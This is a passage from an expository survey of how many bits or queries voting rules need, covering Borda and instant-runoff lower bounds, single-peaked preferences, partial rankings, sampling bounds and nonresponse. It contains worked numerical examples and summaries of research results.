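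These profiles therefore form a fooling set, so Borda needs at least log((m−1)!)/2 bits per voter. For 1,000 options, that is about 4,260 bits, roughly half the number needed to report a full ranking.

Conitzer and Sandholm place maximin between the knockout and Borda, so it needs somewhere from order nm to order nm log m bits in the worst case. No later work appears to have closed this gap.

### Instant-runoff voting

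Conitzer and Sandholm gave a protocol for instant-runoff voting (IRV) that uses order n(log m)² bits for n voters and m candidates, but they proved only that order n log m bits are necessary. This left open for two decades whether IRV could need nearly as few bits as plurality. De Panafieu, Durand and Lang have now ruled that out by raising the lower bound to order n(log m)².

The protocol collects preferences as the count proceeds. Everyone first names a favourite. When an option drops out, only its supporters name their next favourite among the remaining options. The count stops when one option has more than half the votes.

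This is cheap because the option that drops out always has few supporters. With j options left, the weakest has at most n/j votes, so at most n/j voters have to answer again. The total number of answers is therefore at most

n × (1 + 1/m + 1/(m−1) + … + 1/3),

and the fractions add up to roughly the natural logarithm of m. Each answer takes at most log m bits, rounded up, which gives the order n(log m)². With 1,000 options, voters give at most seven answers each on average, or about 46 bits. Some voters have to answer far more often than others, because their favourites keep dropping out.

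The proof that fewer bits would not be enough extends the three-option example. It starts with an electorate in which every possible ranking is equally common. The options tie in every round and drop out in reverse alphabetical order, so A wins. Many ballots have the same effect on this count. With five options, the ballots C, E, D, A, B and C, A, B, D, E both count for C until it drops out and then for A. Exchanging one for the other could never change the winner, so the proof replaces all such ballots with the version that ranks the later letters as high as possible. The fooling set consists of every arrangement of the resulting ballots among the voters.

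If two arrangements give some voter different favourites, swapping that voter's ballot from one arrangement into the other leaves an option one vote short of the others. That option drops out first, and all its votes go to the alphabetically last option, which would otherwise have dropped out immediately. The alphabetically last option then has about twice as many votes as any other, gains another option's votes in each later round, and eventually wins. If the voter's two ballots have the same favourite, the count runs as usual until the ballots first differ, and then the same thing happens with the remaining options.

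The logarithm of the number of arrangements, divided by the number of voters, grows like (log m)²/2 with natural logarithms. For 1,000 options, the full formula gives about 33 bits per voter, so the protocol's 46 bits leave little room for improvement. The lower limit also doesn't depend on the tie-break, since it stays the same when De Panafieu and colleagues add m(m+1)/2 voters whose ballots decide every tie.

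The proof needs a very large electorate because every ranking has to appear equally often at the start. With ten options, that takes at least 3.6 million voters, and with 1,000 options the number of voters has more than 2,500 digits. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a protocol that needs fewer bits for a company with 1,000 options and 10,000 users. De Panafieu and colleagues suggest working out the exact number of bits needed for small numbers of options and voters. They also recommend building the existing protocol into online voting platforms, though they concede that voters must stay online or come back when prompted, which is unrealistic for large political elections.

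### When the options lie on a line

All these limits assume that voters can hold any ranking. The rules need far fewer bits if preferences are single-peaked, as in Walsh's example, meaning that the options lie on a line and each voter likes options less the further they are from a favourite in either direction.

A voter's last choice must then be at one end of the line. The organisers can ask the voter which of the two end options is worse, rank that option last, remove it from the line and repeat with the remaining options. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) point out in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* that this reveals the whole ranking of m options in m−1 comparisons. For 1,000 options, that is 999 comparisons, whereas an unrestricted ranking can take more than 8,500.

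*Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (Conitzer, 2014) shows that organisers who don't know the order of the options along the line can still learn each voter's ranking with a number of comparisons of order m, if they know one other voter's full ranking. They need fewer comparisons if they know each option's numerical position and voters rank options by distance from their own position. Each comparison then shows which side of the midpoint between two options the voter is on. With 1,000 options there are 499,500 midpoints, and repeated halving locates the voter among them in 19 comparisons, which fixes the full ranking.

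Finding just the winner is easier still under rules that elect the Condorcet winner. If the number of voters is odd, the median of their favourite options is the Condorcet winner, so voters need to report only their favourites. For 1,000 options, Copeland therefore needs only ten bits per voter instead of thousands. Ranking all the options by majority vote still takes on the order of nm comparisons if the organisers know only the order of the options, as Conitzer shows.

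IRV also becomes cheaper, falling to order n log m. When an option drops out, each supporter's next favourite is the nearest remaining option on the left or the right, so one bit replaces a whole name. With 1,000 options, the protocol's cost falls from about 46 bits per voter to 16. De Panafieu and colleagues work through a case with 18 voters and five options, numbered 0 to 4 along the line. The options have 4, 2, 5, 4 and 3 first places:

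1. Everyone names a favourite in three bits, 54 in total.
2. Option 1 drops out. Its two supporters each send one bit, and both move left to option 0.
3. Option 4 drops out. It was at the end of the line, so its three votes can only go to option 3, and nobody has to answer.
4. Option 2 drops out. Its five supporters send one bit each. Two move left and three move right, and option 3 wins by ten votes to eight.

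The total is 61 bits. The first 54 would have been enough to find the Condorcet winner, option 2, which is the middle favourite and which IRV eliminated.

Whether real preferences have this structure depends on the question. Conitzer thinks it more plausible for numerical choices, such as the size of a budget, than for political candidates, who may be left-wing on social issues and right-wing on economic ones. With two such dimensions, majority cycles can return. Elkind and colleagues expect real data to fit strict restrictions like this one only rarely, although some datasets come close. *Elicitation for Preferences Single Peaked on Trees* (2016) studies a looser structure, with options on a branching tree instead of a line, and finds that identifying an option that no rival beats by majority takes far fewer comparisons than learning the full rankings.

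An organiser who wrongly assumes that voters' preferences are single-peaked along a line can't discover the mistake from the answers, because every possible set of answers produces a valid single-peaked ranking. Suppose a voter likes a strict policy best, a permissive one next and a compromise least. Asked about the two ends, the voter prefers strict, so the organiser ranks permissive last. Asked about strict and the compromise, the voter again prefers strict. The organiser records strict, compromise, permissive, with the last two in the wrong order. Asking some voters to make a few extra comparisons would test the assumption with little extra effort.

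### Settling for an approximate winner

Service and Adams ask how many bits it takes to find an option whose score is close to the winner's. Under Borda, the organisers can divide each ranking into k equal blocks and ask each voter which block each option is in. This leaves each option's total uncertain by at most nm/k points. The winner has at least the average score, n(m−1)/2, so if k is 4/ε, rounded up, the option with the highest possible total has at least 1−ε times the winner's score. The voters send a number of bits of order nm log(1/ε), without the factor log m.

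At realistic sizes the saving is modest. A 90% guarantee takes 40 blocks, or six bits per option, so with 1,000 options each voter sends 6,000 bits, compared with about 8,500 for a full ranking. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because an option picked at random averages half the maximum score. If the winner averages 600 points per ballot out of 999, an option with 540 meets the 90% guarantee, although the average option has about 500. Service and Adams prove that any guarantee above about 71% takes order nm bits, and they conjecture that the same holds for every fixed percentage.

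In Conitzer and Sandholm's fooling sets, the winner leads by only a constant number of points, so in a large election the runner-up would be an excellent approximation. Service and Adams therefore need stronger fooling sets, with profiles where w is far ahead and mixtures where it is far behind. They prove that such sets exist by showing that randomly generated profiles have the required properties with probability above zero.

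For Bucklin, where a lower score is better, approximation helps even less. Getting within any fixed factor ρ of the winner's score takes at least order nm/ρ² bits, and order nm is enough to find the exact winner. A protocol can need a lower order of bits only if the permitted factor grows with the number of options. For example, with 1,000 options and a permitted factor of about 100, the protocol asks each voter for their top ten, which takes about 100 bits per voter. If some option is in the top ten for more than half the voters, these lists identify the true winner. Otherwise, every option's score is between 11 and 1,000, so any option satisfies the guarantee and the organisers have learned almost nothing about which to choose.

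Under Copeland, guarantees above about 71% again take at least order nm bits. Finding the exact winner takes order nm log m bits, so an approximation that needs fewer bits may exist, but Service and Adams do not find one. They leave maximin for later work.

### Is a cheap rule a better rule?

Conitzer and Sandholm suggest that on minor issues, people may accept slightly less representative outcomes if the rule greatly reduces the burden on voters. Service and Adams reply that approximating the rule the group actually prefers is more natural. This is a good answer in principle, because a group that wants Borda's broad comparison of options has no obvious reason to settle for counting favourites. But Service and Adams's protocol doesn't suit minor issues. If 8,500 bits are too many, the 6,000 it needs probably are too, whereas plurality needs ten.

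For a choice among ten policies, saving bits is a poor reason to change rules, since a full ranking takes only 22 bits per voter and IRV's protocol takes about seven on average. The differences matter with hundreds or thousands of options, where IRV has an advantage over Borda and Copeland because it finds its exact winner with a few answers from each voter.

The limits also describe unusually hard electorates. Borda's fooling set consists of profiles in which every option has the same score, and IRV's consists of profiles that tie in every round. An electorate with a clear favourite may need far fewer answers. On the sushi rankings, Lu and Boutilier's adaptive questions found the Borda winner with less than half the comparisons needed for a full ranking. But the limits show that no way of choosing questions can guarantee such savings in advance. An organiser who promises voters a maximum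 number of questions has to choose a rule that needs few bits, know something about the structure of voters' preferences, or accept an outcome that may not be the rule's true winner. A group that accepts such an outcome could stop judging outcomes by the rule and require only a guarantee about overall welfare, which *Tree Plurality Veto* (2026) proves takes at least order n bits.

Bits are also a poor measure of a voter's effort. Reporting a preference between two long policy documents takes one bit, as does reporting a preference between tea and coffee. Plurality's ten bits are the most misleading figure in the table, because a voter has to consider all 1,000 options to answer honestly.

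## What questions about only a few options can reveal

When there are too many options for any one person to consider, each person can rank a few, with different people ranking different ones, and the organisers can combine the answers. Deliberation platforms such as Polis already show each user only some of other people's statements, although they ask for approval or disapproval instead of a ranking. Suppose the organisers can ask as many people as they like, but each person ranks only t of the m options, where t is smaller than m.

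*Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz, 2024) works out what the organisers can learn from questions about only a few options. In its model, each question names at most t options, and the answer gives the exact share of the population that holds each possible ranking of them. Real surveys are less precise, so under the same limit they can't settle anything that these answers leave open.

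Answers to questions about only some of the options provably don't always identify the plurality winner, even if each question leaves out just one option and the organisers ask about every such set. With ten policies, the organisers could know exactly how the population ranks every set of nine and still not know which policy has the most first places. With m options, no method can guarantee more than a 1 in m chance of naming the winner, which is no better than picking at random.

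### Electorates that give the same answers

Even when there are only three options, asking each voter to compare only two may not reveal how many voters rank each option first. Suppose half the voters in one electorate rank the options A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In a second electorate, half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Voters in both electorates split evenly on every pair, so organisers can't distinguish the two electorates from these comparisons. Yet no one in the first electorate ranks B first, while half the voters in the second do.

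The organisers could still safely choose C for this pair of electorates, because it ties for first place in both. The proof removes this shared winner by mixing copies of the electorates with the options' roles swapped. With three options, the mixture simplifies to four equal groups, who rank the options A, B, C; A, C, B; B, C, A; and C, B, A. Everyone puts A either first or last, and every pair still splits evenly, but A now has half the first places, while B and C have a quarter each.

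Giving B or C the special role produces two more electorates, one won outright by B and the other by C. All three electorates give the same answers, so a method that always makes the same choice from the same answers is right in only one of them. A method that chooses at random must give at least one of the three options no more than a one-in-three chance, and in the electorate where that option wins, the method is right with only that probability.

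For larger m, the construction has every voter place A and B next to each other. A coin toss puts each of the other m−2 options above or below this pair, and the options on each side are in random order. A comes before B if the number of options above the pair is even, and B comes before A if it is odd. A question that leaves out any of the other options hides whether this number is odd or even, so A and B seem to be in random order. But A or B can be first only when no options are above the pair, and since zero is even, A gets some first places and B gets none. Mixing copies of this electorate, as before, gives m electorates with m different winners.

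With t = m−1, the hidden differences in this construction are small. For ten options, the winner leads each rival by only one first place per 2,304 voters. Questions about fewer options can miss much larger differences. Suppose half the voters rank policy A first out of ten, the other half rank it last, and everyone ranks the other nine at random. A gets 50% of the first places and every other policy gets under 6%, but all 45 pairs split evenly, so organisers who ask only about pairs can't tell A from the rest.

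### Instant-runoff voting

Halpern and colleagues prove the same result for IRV: for every t below m, no method can guarantee more than a 1 in m chance of finding the winner. A case with five voters shows why. Three of them rank the options A, C, B; B, A, C; and C, B, A. The other two hold opposite rankings, so they cancel out in every pair:

| Last two voters | First places for A, B, C | Removed first | Final round | Winner |
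|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and C, B, A | 2, 1, 2 | B | A 3, C 2 | A |
| B, A, C and C, A, B | 1, 2, 2 | A | C 3, B 2 | C |
| A, C, B and B, C, A | 2, 2, 1 | C | B 3, A 2 | B |

In all three cases, A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, each by three votes to two, so questions about pairs can't reveal who wins.

The general proof has the same structure. A large group of voters hold rankings for which the first removal determines all the later ones. A small group decides which option is removed first, and only questions about all m options can reveal its choice. The final result need not be close. If 100 voters held each of the first three rankings, the winner would beat its last rival by 201 votes to 101.

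These results assume that voters can hold any ranking. If the options lie on a known line and preferences are single-peaked, questions about pairs are enough for both rules. A voter prefers an option to its right-hand neighbour exactly when the voter's favourite is that option or one further left. The share of voters who prefer each option to its right-hand neighbour is therefore the share whose favourite is at or to the left of that option, and subtracting each share from the next gives each option's share of first places. After IRV removes an option, the organisers can do the same with the remaining options.

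### Which rules small sets can settle

Questions about two options at a time (t = 2) are enough to compute Borda scores, because an option's score is the sum of its votes in all its pairwise contests. They are also enough for Copeland, maximin and ranked pairs, which depend only on pairwise counts.

Other scoring rules need larger sets. Suppose the organisers ask about every set of t options and count how often each option comes k-th. An option in j-th place on a voter's full ranking comes k-th in

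C(j−1, k−1) × C(m−j, t−k)

of these sets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is because the set must include k−1 of the j−1 options above it and t−k of the m−j options below it. The organisers can therefore compute any scoring rule whose points are a weighted sum of these numbers for k = 1 to t. Bentert and Skowron, in *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates*, found this family of rules in a model where each voter ranks a random set. Halpern and colleagues prove that no other scoring rule is possible. For any rule outside the family, the 1 in m limit applies.

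The family consists of all polynomials in the place j of degree t−1 or less, because each of these numbers is a polynomial of degree t−1 and their weighted sums include every polynomial up to that degree. So sets of two work only when the points fall on a straight line, which means Borda or its reverse. Sets of three also work when the points fall on a parabola, such as 81, 64, 49 and so on down to 0 for ten options.

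Plurality gives points only to first place. A polynomial that matches its points is therefore zero at the other m−1 places but not at first place, so its degree must be at least m−1, which requires t = m. Veto and k-approval fail for a similar reason. Their points stay level, drop once and stay level again, and a polynomial through them must turn at least m−2 times.

Suppose a survey shows each person three of ten policies and asks them to name a favourite. If it covers all sets of three equally, counting the favourites is equivalent to a scoring rule that gives 36, 28, 21, 15, 10, 6, 3, 1, 0 and 0 points to each person's first to tenth choices. Second place is worth 78% of first place, which is much closer to Borda than to plurality, the rule the survey might seem to measure. Even if each person sees nine of the ten policies, second place is worth a ninth of first place.

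A group may be satisfied with a rule close to the one it wants. The harmonic rule gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. For 50 options, Bentert and Skowron calculate that sets of five options can reproduce these points to within 0.15 at every place, sets of ten to within 0.03, and sets of 20 to within 0.0003. Small errors in the points can still change the winner of a close vote.

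### How many sets to ask about

Let t* be the smallest set size that is enough to identify the winner under a given scoring rule. To be certain of the winner in every electorate, the organisers must ask about enough sets that every group of t* options appears together in at least one of them. If the set size is fixed, the number of sets required is of order m^(t*), where m is the number of options.

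Finding the Borda winner requires asking about every pair of options. Suppose every voter ranks A immediately above B, and the rankings are otherwise random. Voters split evenly on every other pair, so A is the Borda winner. If every voter ranks B immediately above A instead, B wins. Organisers who don't ask about this pair can't tell the two electorates apart.

With 100 options there are 4,950 pairs. A set of five options contains ten pairs, so the organisers need at least 495 such sets to cover them all. A rule with t* = 3 requires them to cover all 161,700 trios, which takes at least 16,170 sets of five. Each set also needs enough respondents to give reliable shares. The organisers can find a Condorcet winner, if there is one, by comparing at most 192 pairs. They run a knockout and then compare its winner with every option it hasn't yet faced.

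Choosing the sets at random doesn't help much. With ten options, a method that covers half the pairs can't guarantee more than a 60% chance of finding the Borda winner. The true limit may be lower, and Halpern and colleagues have determined it only for three options. In that case, asking about one pair guarantees no more than the one-in-three chance of a random guess, and asking about two of the three pairs guarantees only a one-in-two chance. The best method with two pairs picks an option at random and asks about both pairs that include it, which gives its exact Borda score. It chooses that option if the score is above average and otherwise picks one of the other two at random.

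### Everyone's favourites or random sets

A group can instead ask everyone for a top-k ballot. Each person looks through all the options but ranks only their k favorites. Bentert and Skowron compare top-k ballots with asking each person to rank k randomly chosen options. They judge each method by dividing the score of the option it chooses by the true winner's score.

With top-k ballots, the guarantee can be poor however many people take part. Suppose everyone ranks their top three out of ten options, and all ten options get the same number of visible Borda points, 2.4 per voter. The organisers choose A, which 27% of voters rank first and all the others would rank last. A different 27% rank B first, and all the others would rank it fourth. On full rankings, A would score 2.4 points per voter and B 6.8, so the chosen option has 35% of the winner's score. A is also well below the average score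 of 4.5. No way of counting top-three ballots can guarantee a higher share of the winner's score.

Ayadi, Ben Amor and Lang independently obtained similar bounds. Their *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots* (2020) also covers Copeland, for which there is no guarantee at all, because the chosen option might lose every contest while another option wins every contest. The table compares what each form of question can guarantee if the whole population answers:

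| Rule | Everyone's top k | Exact answers about every set of t options, t below m |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Exact winner | 1 in m chance of the winner |
| k-approval | Exact winner | 1 in m chance of the winner |
| Borda | About k/m of the winner's score | Exact winner from t = 2 |
| Maximin | About 1/(m−k) of the winner's score | Exact winner from t = 2 |
| Copeland | No guarantee | Exact winner from t = 2 |

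Top-k ballots work better in typical electorates than in the worst case. Ayadi and colleagues used the Mallows model to simulate 500 voters ranking seven options. When voters agreed fairly closely, top-two ballots were enough to identify the true winner every time under both Borda and Copeland. With much weaker agreement, the success rates were 87% for Borda and 84% for Copeland. When the rankings were completely random, they fell to 58% and 43%.

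In samples of 50 voters from the 12-candidate Dublin North election, top-three ballots were enough to identify the winner about 75% of the time under most rules and 82% under instant-runoff voting (IRV). The harmonic rule did best, at 92%, because it gives most weight to the ranks voters had filled in. Accuracy rose with the number of voters sampled and reached 100% in large enough samples.

These results depend on voters sharing a broad order of preference. Bentert and Skowron also simulated electorates without one, using 50 options and up to 1,000 voters. In one model, voters and options lay at random points on a line, and each voter preferred the nearer options. In another, the voters came from three groups, each with its own central ranking. Under Borda, rankings of random sets did much better than top-k ballots in both models. In the first model, this is probably because a voter's top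 few options are close together on the line, so the ballot doesn't show which more distant options the voter could accept. When a few hundred voters each compared just two random options, that was usually enough to find an option that scored nearly as well as the winner.

Top-k ballots did better under Borda when voters' rankings were completely random or random single-peaked. Under maximin they usually did better too, but on the line they sometimes chose much worse options. Random sets needed about 1,000 voters ranking eight options each to give good results under maximin. A good score also doesn't mean the method found the winner, because random sets may pick either of two nearly level options.

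Opinion on contested questions about AI behaviour may divide into camps, so the tests with several groups are probably the better guide. They favour random sets if the group uses Borda.

### Shorter ballots in instant-runoff elections

Instant-runoff voting (IRV) can't use rankings of random sets of candidates, so organisers who want to spare voters effort usually limit how many candidates each voter can rank. Oakland lets voters rank up to three, Alaska four and New York City five. If every candidate a voter ranked is eliminated, that ballot no longer counts in later rounds.

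Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2022), in *Ballot Length in Instant Runoff Voting*, show that the permitted length can decide who wins. Their method gives this example with 24 voters and four candidates, some of whose supporters rank only one:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A |
| 3 | A, D, C |
| 6 | B |
| 6 | C |
| 3 | D, B |
| 2 | D, C |

If voters may name only one candidate, A wins with seven votes. If they may rank two, D drops out first, and its votes bring B to nine and C to eight. A drops out next with seven, and none of its ballots ranks B or C, so B wins by nine votes to eight. If voters may rank three candidates, three of A's ballots go to C, which beats B by eleven votes to nine.

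With m candidates, up to m−1 different ones can win as the ballot length changes. Almost any sequence of winners is possible, including one candidate winning at every odd length and another at every even length. The only restriction is that a candidate can't win at length h if it is among the first h eliminated when voters can rank everyone. Single-peaked preferences rule out m−1 winners when there are at least five candidates, but the number of winners can still grow like √m.

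Tomlinson and colleagues shortened the ballots from 168 real elections to see how often ballot length changes the winner. It did in a quarter of them, producing two different winners in 41 elections and three in one. Burlington's 2009 election for mayor had six candidates, and when each ballot could rank only two of them, the result was so close that a few votes could have changed it.

Simulations suggest that ranking only three options is not enough when the list is long. When 1,000 voters ranked the candidates at random, three-place ballots produced the same instant-runoff (IRV) winner as full rankings less than half the time once there were 12 candidates. When voters and candidates were placed along a line, this happened once there were nine candidates. On the line, though, ballots with room for more than half the candidates almost always produced the same winner as full rankings.

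The tests assume that a voter with a shorter ballot submits the same ranking, cut off earlier, but real voters may adapt their rankings to the limit. Tomlinson and colleagues mention research on Boston's school admissions, where a limit of five choices led parents to list schools strategically. A voter who expects a favourite to drop out might use one of three places for a safer candidate, which would make short ballots less reliable evidence of what people prefer.

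### Choosing the rule and the questions together

An organiser who chooses a voting rule before designing the survey may find that the survey can't determine the winner under that rule. If a company has 1,000 possible policies and no user can consider them all, it can't promise to adopt the plurality or IRV winner, however many users it asks. Asking each user for their next-best option doesn't help, since even the first question requires them to consider the whole list. The company has to shorten the list, find some structure in people's preferences, or use a rule that works with comparisons among small sets of policies.

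The reverse mistake is to collect answers before choosing a rule. If the company has asked everyone for a single favourite, it knows the plurality winner exactly. But if it then decides that Borda would be fairer, it can guarantee only that its choice has at least about 0.1% of the Borda winner's score, and more answers of the same kind won't improve that guarantee.

Changing the rule to suit the questions also changes the kind of policy the group selects. In the example where half the voters put policy A first and half put it last, plurality elects A easily, while Borda ties it with the other nine. A group that wants to avoid divisive policies may welcome that, but one that wants the policy with the most enthusiastic supporters should be reluctant to switch to Borda just because pairs are easier to ask about.

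## Sampling people and predicting missing votes

Halpern and colleagues assume that organisers know exactly what share of the population holds each view. A company that hears from only some of its users has to estimate those shares, so it can't be certain of the winner. But if it accepts a small chance of error, it can pick one without asking most of them.

### How many people to ask

Suppose the organisers pick ℓ users at random, and all of them say whether they approve of a policy. Let p be the share of the whole population that approves and p̂ the share of the sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the two are at least t apart:

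P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2ℓt²)

For an estimate within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, t is 0.02 and the right-hand side is 0.05. Solving for ℓ gives ln(40)/(2 × 0.02²), or about 4,600 people. Pollsters' usual formula gives about 2,400, but it relies on an approximation, while Hoeffding's inequality holds for every sample size.

The inequality doesn't depend on the size of the population. A randomly chosen user approves with probability p whether the company has 10,000 users or 100 million, and the only source of error is which users happen to be chosen. Greater precision costs more money because halving the permitted error quadruples the required sample.

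A group that only wants to know who wins can use rough estimates if the winner is far ahead. *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections* (Bhattacharyya and Dey, 2015) calculates how many complete ballots the organisers must sample to find the option the whole population would elect. The number depends on the margin of victory, which is the smallest number of ballots that would have to change to produce a different winner. The calculation assumes a margin of at least εn ballots and allows a probability δ of naming the wrong winner.

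Under Borda, a large margin implies a large lead. Take a ballot that ranks the winner w above a rival x, and replace it with one that ranks x first and w last. This cuts w's lead over x by at least m−1 points. Since w must survive εn/2 such changes, its lead is at least (m−1)εn/2. The sample therefore elects w if its estimate of every option's average score is off by less than (m−1)ε/4. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a larger error for one option. Adding up these chances for all m options shows that it is enough to sample

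ℓ = 8 ln(2m/δ)/ε²

ballots. With ten options, a margin of 5% of the ballots and a 5% chance of error, that is about 19,000. With 1,000 options it is about 34,000, because m appears only inside the logarithm.

The table gives Bhattacharyya and Dey's bounds for other rules, leaving out constant factors:

| Rule | Sample that is enough | Sample that any method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, plurality with runoff | log(1/δ)/ε² | log(1/δ)/ε² |
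| k-approval, for fixed δ | log(k+1)/ε² | log(k+1)/ε² |
| Borda, approval, maximin, Bucklin, for fixed δ | log(m)/ε² | log(m)/ε² |
| Copeland | log³(m/δ)/ε² | log(m)/ε², for fixed δ |
| IRV | m²(m + log(1/δ))/ε² | log(1/δ)/ε² |

Under plurality, the number of options makes no difference. First-place shares add up to one, so only a few options can have a large share, and estimates of tiny shares hardly vary from sample to sample. Under Borda, all the losing options can have scores close to the average, and each one adds to the chance that a random sample puts a loser first. For IRV, the upper and lower bounds are far apart.

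A close vote needs a large sample under any of these rules. Even with two options, it takes a sample of order 1/ε² to tell which way a nearly evenly split population leans. *Query-efficient winner prediction in district-based elections* (2026) notes that this limit applies to margins of at least order √n ballots. With a million voters and a margin of 1,000, 1/ε² is a million, so sampling saves little or nothing. The organisers won't know the margin beforehand, but Dey's thesis, *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017), also gives ways to estimate it from a sample.

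### One random comparison at a time

These samples consist of complete rankings, which few users will supply. *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies* (Lee, Goel and colleagues, 2014) replaces them with single comparisons. Its method picks a voter and two options at random, asks which the voter prefers, and gives that option a point. It repeats this many times and elects the option with the most points.

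Because Borda scores add up pairwise votes, the chance that the next question earns a point for option x is proportional to x's Borda score, and the points estimate the scores directly. Lee and colleagues prove that a number of comparisons of order

(m/ε²) ln(m/δ)

finds, with probability at least 1−δ, an option with at least 1−ε times the Borda winner's score. This total doesn't depend on the number of voters, so each extra voter reduces everyone's share of the work. For 1,000 options, a 90% guarantee and a 5% chance of failure, the formula without its constant gives about a million comparisons, or one each from a million voters. Service and Adams's protocol takes 6,000 bits from every voter for the same percentage, although it never fails.

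Lee and colleagues tested the method on a Finnish consultation about off-road traffic law, in which 308 people ranked proposals on 41 topics. The number of comparisons needed rose roughly linearly with the number of proposals. If this trend continues, 1,000 participants ranking 100 proposals would each need to make about 19 comparisons for an error of 5%, or eight for 10%. But the largest topic had only 15 proposals, so this is a long extrapolation. People also took less time per comparison when they ranked a small group of proposals than when they compared two at a time, so ranking groups could cut the total time by up to two-thirds.

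### The chance that an option wins

Sampling also helps with the ballots the organisers already have. They can work out an option's winning probability, the share of completions in which it wins, as well as whether it can win at all. For the five voters and three default policies, A has a 58% chance of winning and B has 42%, counting a tie as half a win.

Computing an option's exact probability of winning is usually infeasible for larger profiles. *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners Given Partial Orders* (2014) points out that if every completion has some probability, the possible winners are exactly the options with a winning probability above zero, so computing the probability is at least as hard as finding the possible winners. It can be harder. In *Probabilistic Possible Winner Determination* (2010), Bachrach, Betzler and Faliszewski proved that counting the completions in which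 an option wins is #P-hard even under plurality and veto, where testing for a possible winner is fast. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

An option's winning probability is much easier to estimate than to compute exactly. A program fills in each incomplete ballot at random, runs the voting rule, and repeats. By Hoeffding's inequality, 4,600 random completions give an estimate within two percentage points at 95% confidence, however many possible completions there are.

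The policy that lost all 180 of its comparisons could still win under Borda, but if every completion is equally likely, fewer than one in 10,000 brings it even up to the average score, let alone to first place.

A random sample of completions can't reliably distinguish a tiny probability from zero. If it could, it would solve the possible-winner problem, which is NP-complete for most rules. The chance of losing is sometimes easier to estimate precisely. Building on work by Kenig and Kimelfeld, *Probabilistic Inference of Winners in Elections by Independent Random Voters* (2021) uses sampling to estimate this chance to within a chosen percentage of its true value, for some rules in elections with random turnout. A front runner could use such an estimate to learn whether the risk of defeat is one in a thousand or one in a million.

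The larger difficulty is that somebody has to choose the probabilities. Suppose 400 out of 1,000 users have voted, 220 for policy A and 180 for B. If each of the other 600 is independently equally likely to favour either policy, A has about a 95% chance of winning. If each favours B with probability 55%, A's chance drops to about 20%. If all 600 think alike and are equally likely to favour either policy, A's chance is 50%. The 400 votes provide no evidence about which assumption is right unless the people who voted resemble the people who didn't.

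### How many favourites to ask for

Organisers can use the same approach before they design a ballot. Lu and Boutilier consider a group that will ask each voter once for a list of favourites and wants the list to be as short as possible. The group first chooses a limit on max regret and the probability δ with which it is willing to exceed that limit. Then it proceeds as follows:

1. Collect t complete profiles, each representing an electorate like the one it is about to ask. They can come from past votes or from a statistical model of preferences.
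2. For each k, cut every ballot down to its top k options and compute the smallest max regret in each profile.
3. Choose the smallest k for which the share of profiles within the limit is above 1 − δ − ξ, where ξ allows for sampling error.

If t is at least ln(2(m−2)/η)/(2ξ²), then with probability 1−η the chosen k is no larger than the ideal one, and it meets the regret limit with probability above 1 − δ − 2ξ.

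In one example with ten options and 100 simulated profiles, the method recommends top-four lists to keep maximum regret within half a point per voter. With δ at 10%, 100 profiles guarantee success only 56% of the time. Raising this to 88% takes 28,842 profiles. Each profile is a whole electorate, so a company would almost certainly have to generate them from a model, and the guarantee would hold only for electorates that the model describes.

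The required list length depends mainly on how much voters agree. In simulations with 100 voters and ten options, one to three favourites were usually enough when voters agreed closely, while five to seven were needed when rankings were completely random. The list doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of options. At one intermediate level of agreement, max regret fell to zero with three favourites out of five, six out of ten or eight out of 20. For the 12 candidates in Dublin North, top-five lists almost always kept max regret within two points per voter, and top-seven lists within half a point.

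### When silence is not random

All these sampling methods depend on the people who answer being a random selection. Suppose instead that the company asks all its users whether they approve of a policy, 30% reply, and 60% of those approve. The users who replied and approved make up 18% of all users. The 70% who didn't reply might all disapprove or all approve, so true approval could be anywhere from 18% to 88%.

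More replies at the same response rate don't narrow this range. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) sets out a formula that Dominitz and Manski derived for polls in this position. If a pollster reports the midpoint of the range, here 53%, the worst-case root mean square error is

½ √(r²/N + (1 − r)²)

where r is the response rate and N the number of replies. At a 30% response rate, the error is 35 points with 1,000 replies and still 35 points with a million. If the company instead picks 200 users at random and pursues them until 180 have replied, it is six points. The margin of error that polls usually report covers only the luck of the draw, and the paper recommends that pollsters stop reporting it on its own.

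If we assume that approval among the silent users is within ten points of approval among those who replied, the range for true approval narrows to between 53% and 67%. But we can't tell from the replies whether ten points is the right figure.

Statisticians distinguish three patterns of missing answers. Answers may be missing completely at random. They may be missing in a way that depends only on something the organisers know, such as age, in which case weighting the replies by age removes the bias. Or they may be missing in a way that depends on the answer itself, for example because people who dislike a policy are more likely to reply. Weighting by age doesn't correct for this, since dissatisfied 30-year-olds are still more likely to reply than satisfied ones.

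### Predicting individual votes

Participation platforms already predict some missing votes, because nobody can vote on thousands of statements. Polis replaces each missing vote with the statement's average vote before it sorts people into opinion groups. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes how Community Notes, which lets users of a social network rate one another's corrections, fits a statistical model to the ratings people gave and uses it to estimate the missing ones. The model gives each person and each correction a position on a hidden scale, and predicts higher ratings when the positions match.

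Predictions can also stand in for absent voters. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) studies groups that make a series of decisions. Each member has a separate program that learns from their earlier votes and votes only when they are away. Absences made influence more unequal and left some members on the losing side for longer. With the programs voting, most measures of fairness did not differ significantly from those under full attendance. The programs learn from each voter's own past choices, and a company has no such record for users who have never answered anything.

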